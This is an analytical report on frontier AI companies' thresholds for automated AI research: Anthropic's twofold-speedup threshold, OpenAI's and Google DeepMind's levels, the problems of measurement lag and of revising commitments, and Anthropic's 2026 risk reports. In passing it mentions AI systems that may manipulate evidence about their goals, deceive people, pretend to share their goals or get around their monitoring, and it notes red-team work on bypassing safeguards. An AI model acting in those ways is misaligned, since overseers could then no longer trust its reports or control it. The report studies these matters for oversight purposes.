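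The last two conditions have different standards of proof. A substantial role for automation only has to be plausible. That is a low standard but probably a reasonable one, because it is so hard to divide credit between researchers, AI and chips. Further acceleration has to seem "likely". In April, Anthropic had written only that it "could" follow, so the July revision raised this standard too.

The condition about further acceleration is close to requiring that the loop has passed its critical point, but a company below that point could still keep speeding up for a while if it bought chips fast enough. This condition is also the hardest to check. A doubled pace might be visible in test scores, but whether it will lead to more acceleration depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and published estimates of that fall on both sides of the critical value.

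### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and version 3.4 keeps this division. The plans for the automated-research threshold are:

- ambitious and possibly unconventional "moonshot" projects to secure its models against the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that records all critical AI development and uses AI to look through the records for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems
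- systematic tests of Claude's behavior, including adversarial tests and attempts to read the model's internal workings
- an internal team that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs, who get paid for finding them
- published Risk Reports on all of this, which outside experts review

Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026, without waiting for the threshold. That is good for safety, but it means crossing the threshold changes less than the list suggests. Many of the plans also come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public but "not hard commitments".

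The industry recommendations are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It should make the same argument about its own employees, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals, and treat the evidence with suspicion, since AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

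Anthropic firmly commits to outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the company's conclusions. At least one outside reviewer must then see the report with only legally necessary redactions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

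A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. But the acceleration test is about the pace of progress across models, including future ones. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold before it has any model to which the review requirement clearly applies. Zinner notes that Anthropic published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not met the threshold, then announced a day later that the company had.

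Anthropic has also promised to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
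- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. It also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

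Anthropic gave up the 2025 policy's fixed security requirement in exchange for more reporting and a conditional promise to delay. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved with the policy, argues that the old commitments were never as binding as many people thought, because Anthropic could always revise them. The 2025 footnote supports this. GovAI, a research group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company wouldn't follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still relied largely on what Anthropic said about itself.

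### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is a form of researcher uplift, but OpenAI doesn't quantify it. OpenAI requires stronger security at this level.

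The Critical level is full automation of AI research. OpenAI's leading indicator for it is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, such as going from o1 to o3 (two of its reasoning models) in four weeks. The faster pace has to last for several months. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, but it has to say so publicly.

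Five times the normal pace is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power keeps growing at its usual rate and supplies half of normal progress. Under those assumptions, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. If researchers and experiment chips matter equally, researchers would have to be 81 times as productive, compared with nine times for Anthropic's threshold.

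Requiring the pace to last for several months protects OpenAI from a false alarm, but it also delays the warning. In the three months it might take to confirm a fivefold pace, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress. The superhuman research scientist is supposed to give an earlier warning, though OpenAI would first have to decide how to recognize one.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress, a software progress multiplier of 3, as an example of the acceleration that would matter. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, this is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling of overall progress.

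By September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety policy had separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both levels call for stronger security, and Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

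| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | How long it must last | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the rate of overall progress, observed or expected | Expected rate without significant AI help, and fastest extended rate without it | Not stated | Security projects, monitoring, reports and outside review; delay only in some situations |
| OpenAI, High, April 2025 | Help equal to a skilled engineer for each researcher | Researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Stronger security |
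| OpenAI, Critical, April 2025 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration, September 2025 | Substantially faster AI progress | Past rates | Not stated | Stronger security and a safety review |

OpenAI's policy has the strictest consequence, but its threshold is also the furthest away. Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier and requires much less of the company. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold and stay well below OpenAI's Critical level for years, or pass both within a few months if its pace kept doubling. Because the thresholds differ, knowing that a company has met its own doesn't show which company is closest to runaway progress.

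### Perplexity as a limit on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes, however fast it gets there. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted "evolving limits", with proof of sufficient safeguards before developers passed each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted AI companies to agree on the limits together.

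They suggested perplexity as a measure of progress toward such limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity avoids several problems with a speedup threshold, because a company can measure it on a single model without setting a baseline, guessing what would have happened without AI, or deciding who deserves credit for the progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls it a good candidate for one of the better tracking measures the field needs, and credits OpenAI with publishing its figures despite a real downside for the company.

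Those figures also show how hard it would be to choose a limit. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the models began solving open mathematics problems. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Few people could have predicted that such a small change would separate GPT-3.5 from a model that does original mathematics, so it is hard to say what another fall of 0.05 would bring.

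A limit on capability also gives no fixed amount of warning, so anyone using one would still need to know how fast progress was going. Suppose companies agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 when the best model was at 0.76. They would have 2.7 years to prepare at the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before February 2026, but less than five months at the rate since then.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in a December 4 reply that the two companies' loss figures can't be compared, because each measures loss on its own code. A shared test could fix that, but a company near the limit could still game it, for example by training its base model on less code like that in the test and teaching the same skills later.

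Kaplan's objection about later training is harder to answer. A limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, around 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. At the recent rate of improvement in Anthropic's models, that gap is about six months of progress, and a limit based only on loss would have missed it. Companies could add a second limit on what models can do after all their training, but this would bring back the problem of finding tests that stay hard enough.

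The proposal in Altman and Brockman's essay has no number in it, and *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because other companies are supposed to help work out the proposal. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But the essay names no outside body to check whether a company has reached a limit or whether its safeguards are sufficient. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

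## Whether an alarm point can be fixed in advance

Companies write thresholds before they expect to meet them, so that people can decide in advance what would worry them and what they would do about it. Later they only have to check whether it has happened. For an alarm on the speed of AI research to work, four things have to be true:

- Some value of the speedup multiplier is worth acting on.
- Somebody can detect that value in time to act.
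- The company bound by the alarm won't redefine it as the value gets close.
- The action is still worth its cost when the time comes.

An alarm that fails any of these requirements is close to useless. The requirements also affect one another, because a company has more reason to redefine an alarm if the action it triggers is expensive.

### Drawing a line on a smooth curve

The most common complaint about a threshold of 2x is that it's arbitrary, since nothing special happens to a company between 1.99x and 2.01x. In theory the feedback loop has a critical point, but the multiplier alone doesn't show whether a company has passed it.

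The complaint is a version of the sorites paradox. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never makes a heap of something that wasn't one, so it seems that no number of grains can make a heap. Likewise, if a multiplier of 1 is no cause for alarm and adding 0.01 never makes the difference, then a multiplier of 100 is no cause for alarm either.

Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone accepts the conclusion. If 1.1x is clearly too low to act on and 20x is clearly too high to wait for, the alarm belongs somewhere in between. Choosing 2.0x over 2.1x matters little, because the results would be nearly the same. The legal blood-alcohol limit is 0.05% in Utah and 0.08% in other US states, and either limit is easier to enforce than a rule against driving while too drunk.

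Round numbers also make agreement easier. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. An option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too is now called a Schelling point. Companies could more easily agree on "twice as fast" than on "1.87 times as fast". A round number is also harder to move, since a company that raises its limit from 2 to 2.3 will struggle to explain why it shouldn't go to 2.6.

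A more serious objection is that speed may be the wrong quantity to limit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company at 3x that checks its AI systems' work carefully may be safer than one at 1.5x whose staff approve code without reading it. Faster research tends to widen the gap by producing more work to check in less time, though AI can also do some of the checking. A limit on speed may still be useful, because poor oversight is more dangerous when research moves faster.

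People also disagree about whether any speedup would be dangerous. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained.

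Eighteen people is a very small sample, but their disagreement exposes a weakness in one argument for alarm points. Holden Karnofsky made that argument in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to delay an AI model if it has some dangerous capability and certain safeguards are not in place. Karnofsky saw this as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who expect it much later or never, since the second group would expect to do little more than testing. The compromise works when people disagree about timing, but it is much less attractive to someone who expects AI progress to triple in speed and thinks the world will cope.

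### A gauge that runs late

Suppose a company has set its limit at 2. Its true multiplier is 1.5 and doubles every year, as it has for some time. (The baseline is an average of past progress, so the multiplier could have been below 1 a year ago.) The company measures its progress over the previous 12 months, because shorter periods are too noisy.

The true multiplier passes 2 after 5 months. The 12-month average includes the earlier, slower months, so it reaches 2 only after 10.6 months, when the true value is 2.8. If the company then needs three months to check and report the figures, the true value is 3.3 when the report comes out.

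If the multiplier doubles every year, the average is always about 0.72 times the current value, so it is 1.44 when the true multiplier is 2 and 1.2 three months earlier. The alarm therefore has to go off at about 1.2 to give its warning on time. The table shows how this alarm point varies with the multiplier's growth rate.

| Multiplier doubles every | True value when the gauge shows 2 | True value three months later | Reading at which the alarm must go off |
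|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.55 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the alarm would have to go off while the gauge still showed slower-than-normal progress, so a 12-month average can't give a useful warning.

An alarm point of 1.2 is low enough to cause many false alarms. Suppose the gauge has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.2 and the company isn't speeding up at all. A reading of 2 would almost never happen by chance, but a reading of 1.2 or more would happen in about 16% of years. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. An error of 0.2 is optimistic, since METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

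A real acceleration can take a long time to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Its data included a model released in November 2025, 19 months after the change. Someone could have noticed the change sooner, but only after several models had followed the faster trend. It would also have been a poor reason for an alarm about self-improvement, because it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

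Measuring over a shorter period reduces the delay. With a three-month average, the gauge in the example reaches 2 after 6.5 months, when the true value is 2.2. But a single good model can then set off the alarm. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, takes its title from the size of the jump when that model came out. If a company makes eight months of progress in two and otherwise moves at its normal pace, a three-month gauge shows nine months of progress, or 3x, while a 12-month gauge shows 18 months, or 1.5x. The three-month reading doesn't show whether the jump was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, which is the question the analysis addresses.

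Testing what models can do takes time as well. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. More thorough studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards when tests show that a capability is near. An alarm at 1.2 leaves such a buffer. The buffer has to be wide if progress is fast or the safeguards take a long time to build, but a wider buffer means more false alarms.

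### Promises that have already paid off

A company might also detect the threshold in time and then decide, even in good faith, that it no longer applies. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that well-meaning planners who choose the best action at every step can still get a worse result than they would by following a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. It could say that it will never build dams there. But once the houses exist, building dams to protect them is the best choice. People who foresee this build anyway, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. Patents have the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. Economists call it time inconsistency when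 the best plan stops being the best once other people have acted on it.

A promise to pause AI development can have the same problem. A company can benefit as soon as it makes the promise, which can attract safety-minded staff, reassure regulators and encourage competitors to make similar promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka thought this had helped the employees a great deal by making people more willing to accept their working there. By the time the company reaches the threshold, it already has many of these benefits, and pausing seems to bring mostly disadvantages. Competitors who expect the company to change its mind have less reason to hold back in the meantime.

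Kydland and Prescott stressed that the planners in their examples consider the whole future. But nothing makes the planners take account of how their decision affects what people expected of them earlier. Wiser executives alone therefore wouldn't solve the problem, whereas a law against building on the flood plain would, because it removes the choice.

The theory applies only where other people respond to the promise. A model's ability to get around its monitoring, for example, doesn't depend on whether competitors believed the company's safety policy. A company should revise a threshold when better evidence arrives if the threshold is only an estimate of where danger begins. But if the threshold is also meant to influence competitors and governments, revising it freely destroys much of its value. Most safety thresholds serve both purposes, which is why people can disagree so strongly about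 the same revision.

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can be flexible if it specifies in advance how to respond to different circumstances. An AI company could say now what evidence would justify raising its threshold, who would have to agree, and how long it would wait before the change took effect.

A company can also keep the wording and interpret the evidence in its own favor. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

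### Smoke that people can argue about

People can explain away an alarm more easily when the evidence is ambiguous. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

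In Yudkowsky's explanation, people look to one another to see whether it is acceptable to be alarmed, while all of them try to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that general AI would never have such an alarm, because every sign of its approach would be open to dispute, and people would keep arguing until very near the end.

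Part of his reason was that the first impressive thing AI does usually turns out to be easier than people thought. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a computer could play excellent chess without being good at much else. The same can happen with any threshold based on tests. The first tests that models pass are likely to be poor guides to the danger, so a company will often have an honest reason to say that the result doesn't mean what everyone thought it would.

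A published threshold might still work as a fire alarm, because an alarm depends more on people agreeing how to react than on strong evidence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they have practiced since childhood, and suggested that training could make a fairly arbitrary AI milestone work the same way.

Anthropic's experience so far supports Yudkowsky. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and its uncertainty weakened its case. However, Anthropic had adopted these thresholds alone, and those governments and companies had never agreed to react to them.

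### Revision or evasion

Karnofsky argued that people should judge each change to a safety policy on its merits. He wanted it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but thought critics were making every change hard, whatever the reason. A company that has to keep a badly chosen promise may spend its effort on the wrong safeguards or follow the promise's wording without serving its purpose.

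Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic shouldn't pause just because it had once said it would. But people had relied on the old policy, and a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still lose some trust. He also thought announcing the change early was much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. His view seems right, because if companies could break promises without consequence, promises would influence nobody, and Kydland and Prescott's problem would be worse.

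Four questions help to tell an honest revision from an evasion:

- Did the company make the change well before it was close to the threshold?
- Would the same reasoning have led it to tighten the rule if the evidence had pointed the other way?
- Does another safeguard now cover the harm that the old threshold was meant to prevent?
- Will the company keep reporting, for a year or so, whether it would have met the old version?

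The last question is probably the most useful because its answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Reporting both results would do a lot of harm to a company trying to hide a crossing, but little to one that honestly believes its old threshold was wrong.

By this test, Anthropic's February 2026 revision gets a mixed result. The company announced the change openly and gave reasons that apply to other companies too. But it dropped its threshold for automating entry-level research two weeks after saying it was getting hard to rule out that the threshold had been reached. It also stopped promising the written safety case that had gone with that threshold. GovAI noted that the new Risk Reports might include some of the same analysis, which would make them a partial replacement.

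*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a much stricter approach, in which companies would act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. This is a useful check on people who have gradually got used to such behavior. But someone in 2020 knew much less about which signs would matter, and some of those signs may have turned out to be less serious than they sounded.

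### What one company's pause achieves

In a hypothetical case, four companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each would accept a pause if it lowered the total risk by more than 3 points. A company pausing alone would lower the risk by only 2 points, so each keeps going. If all four paused, the risk would fall by 8 points, and each would think the pause worthwhile. Even if one refused, the other three would lower it by 6 points, provided the fourth didn't speed up to take their customers.

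In this example, a promise to pause if two others do is more believable than a promise to pause alone. Karnofsky's 2024 article allowed for something similar, an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitments if a less careful competitor is close to overtaking it. He expected voluntary promises wouldn't be enough in the long run, and that the system would need outside auditors, regulation and probably international agreements.

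By 2026 Karnofsky was more pessimistic about coordination. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone, because of a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic was still in that zone with biological weapons more than nine months after it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025. A company that stopped work on ambiguous evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

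GovAI was more hopeful about the effect of a pause. Stopping would be a credible sign that a company took the danger seriously and might push others to act. A report calling the risk unacceptable wouldn't have the same effect if the company carried on. But a pause is convincing largely because it is expensive, which is also why companies avoid it.

An if-then commitment can be worth having even if it never leads to a pause. A company that expects to reach a threshold in two years can plan what it needs to build by then, and regulators can later require whatever has worked. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, a difficult but achievable goal that took cooperation from many parts of the company. He thought that requirements the company could not meet in the time available, such as protecting its models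 from the best-equipped governments, had mainly distorted its planning.

The first action an alarm triggers should therefore be one that a company can take alone and won't regret if the alarm is false. The company might notify the government, let in outside evaluators or require people to review more of the AI's work. A company has less reason to deny that it has reached a threshold if the result is an extra audit. But an audit doesn't contain a dangerous model, so stronger actions still need separate alarms.

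### Different rules for the same gauge

The table changes only the rule for acting in the earlier example of the company whose multiplier starts at 1.5 and doubles every year. The company still uses a 12-month gauge with a typical error of 0.2 and takes three months to report each reading.

| Rule | Alarm goes off after | True multiplier by then |
|---|---|---|
| Act once the gauge clearly shows more than 2 (a reading of 2.4) | 16.8 months | 4.0 |
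| Act when the gauge reads 2 | 13.6 months | 3.3 |
| Act unless the gauge clearly shows less than 2 (a reading of 1.6) | 9.8 months | 2.6 |
| Take a first, smaller action at a reading of 1.5 | 8.7 months | 2.5 |
| Act on a forecast that wrongly assumes doubling every two years | 9.2 months | 2.6 |
| Act on a forecast that correctly assumes doubling every year | 5 months | 2.0 |

Under the rule in the first row, somebody has to show that the company is over the limit, while under the rule in the third row, the company has to show that it is under. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's test scores, 1.5 to 2.8, would not set off an alarm under the first rule but would under the third. The evolving limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed would also put the burden of proof on the developer.

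Reversing the burden of proof also gives a company a reason to measure well. If it cuts its typical error from 0.2 to 0.1, it doesn't have to act until the gauge reads 1.8. Under the first rule, a company with a noisy gauge gets more time, because an error of 0.5 would let it wait for a reading of 3. But under the reversed rule, a company with a very noisy gauge might have to act all the time, even if its research hadn't sped up.

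With several stages, a mistake about any one threshold does less harm, and the early stages give people practice in responding. But if the multiplier doubles every six months, a company has only six months between a stage at 2 and a stage at 4. The stages also have to measure something that developers can't easily get around. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that models with downloadable weights kept improving at about half the usual rate even when perplexity stayed the same. If that is also true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

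Forecasts do best in the table, but only when the forecasters are right about the trend. In the 2025 survey, the experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. An alarm set at 15% would have gone off for the experts but not for the superforecasters. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% and the experts' only to 20.5%, so under that assumption both groups would have set off the alarm.

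This makes success on month-long projects a promising leading indicator, one that changes before the speedup does. An indicator is useful only if it would surprise people, and many of the forecasters already expected AI to manage day-long tasks by 2027, so they would have learned very little from success on those.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside groups could track, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and what AI systems have permission to do. None is reliable enough by itself. For example, if AI were making more of the important decisions and also making more mistakes, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors.

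An outside judge would help most with the problem of companies redefining their thresholds. A judge who could rule on whether a company had reached its threshold would serve the same purpose as the law against building on the flood plain, especially if the company couldn't replace the judge or change the rule without notice. But the judge would need access to the company's data, and review takes time. If review added two months in the case shown in the table's second row, the true multiplier would be 3.7 when the alarm went off.

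### Waiting for a single crossing

A company could instead set its alarm for one event, such as the first time AI does all of the company's research without people. This threshold seems less arbitrary than a doubling. Schelling argued that armies could keep to a limit of "no gas" more easily than "some gas", because they don't have to agree on how much is too much. "No people" has some of the same clarity, although a company could avoid triggering the alarm by keeping one employee to approve every training run.

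Nobody would need to choose a baseline or average a year of test scores to detect the crossing. But people could still disagree about whether the last few human tasks mattered, and the alarm would come very late. At Davidson and Houlden's median initial speedup of 8x, a company that took three months to confirm the crossing would meanwhile improve its algorithms as much as it normally does in two years.

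It would be harder to redefine the event without anyone noticing. But a company would be more tempted to try, because once it had automated its research, it could pull far ahead of its competitors by ignoring the alarm for a few months. The case for stopping would also be stronger than at a doubled pace, but a company that stopped alone would lose more.

A single crossing is therefore a poor choice for the first alarm, though a better one for the last. A multiplier near 2 can justify an audit or a warning to the government, because both are worth doing even if the reading is wrong. A complete halt needs a trigger that competitors and governments have agreed to recognize. They would probably find it easier to agree on full automation than on a multiplier, which depends on whose baseline they use.

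## How Anthropic's twofold threshold worked in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic said its newest model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. In November, it said it had met the threshold. The two statements refer to different tests, because Anthropic had replaced the threshold once in between and revised the replacement twice. Even so, those months are the best available evidence of what happens to a numerical warning threshold when a company gets close to it.

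### A survey of 16 people

In February the threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this. But when it assessed the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had found that such decisions were becoming too subjective to rely on alone, and it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision. This report covered some of the same ground as the written safety case that Anthropic would have had to produce if the model had reached the threshold, so a mistake about the threshold would have mattered less.

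The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, as many as 17% of the whole staff could disagree (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, in AI or any other field, was very low, but METR didn't think the report adequately supported this. Some of its reasons concerned the survey, including METR's own earlier finding that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also found that Anthropic had considered full automation of research but had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.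 Anthropic was still reasoning about crossing a single threshold, although the policy it adopted in the same month as the report used a doubled pace of progress as its working test.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated an important field. This is decent evidence, but a company can't wait for it before deciding whether to release a model, so METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

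### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to July 15, a week after the final version of the threshold took effect. By then, the company was reporting on both the speed of research and full automation. It said its leading indicators suggested a speedup of less than twofold, so it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but Zinner notes that it also believed its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued.

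Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

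In practice, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. If an index used to rise 15 points a year, it would rise 30 at double the pace and 29.55 at 1.97 times the pace. After nine months, the two paths would be a third of a point apart, which is far too little to detect in the scores of a few models. If the estimate had a typical error of 0.2 in either direction, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, though probably not to a level that most people would ignore.

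"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but someone who read only the public report could easily have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic treated the threshold as unmet until an estimate reached 2. If the company had instead been required to show that the speedup was clearly below 2, the August figures would have led it to treat the threshold as met.

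Anthropic's measures also gave conflicting results for its best model, which it called Model 2 and used only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz compared its scores with those of an earlier model, Mythos 5. On AECI, Anthropic's general index of capability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspected that AECI understated the improvement because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and hadn't given it many general skills. If so, a general index can miss progress in the skills that speed up AI research the most.

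Anthropic didn't have to show the private version to outsiders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had been able to request an outside review of risk reports since April, but it didn't request one for August. METR reviewed the section on automated research because it was already working inside the company on its own estimate of the acceleration. The Trust is also a weaker check than a fully independent judge. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule it.

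In its review, published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because METR described the threshold as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. The review came out 113 days after July 15. If Anthropic was moving at twice its normal pace, it had made more than seven months of normal progress in that time.

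### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, which in the United States requires first filing a description of the company's business and its risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it.

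METR's two reports came out three days later. On November 6, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's estimate and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the policy requires only that AI plausibly played a substantial role, so Anthropic could meet that condition without its staff agreeing on how much AI contributed.

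In the second amendment, filed on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, and removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. It had reached this conclusion from its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not from the performance of its current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, a document about the model's abilities and risks, it had written that the model didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The company had therefore met the part of the threshold about the pace of progress, based on a forecast.

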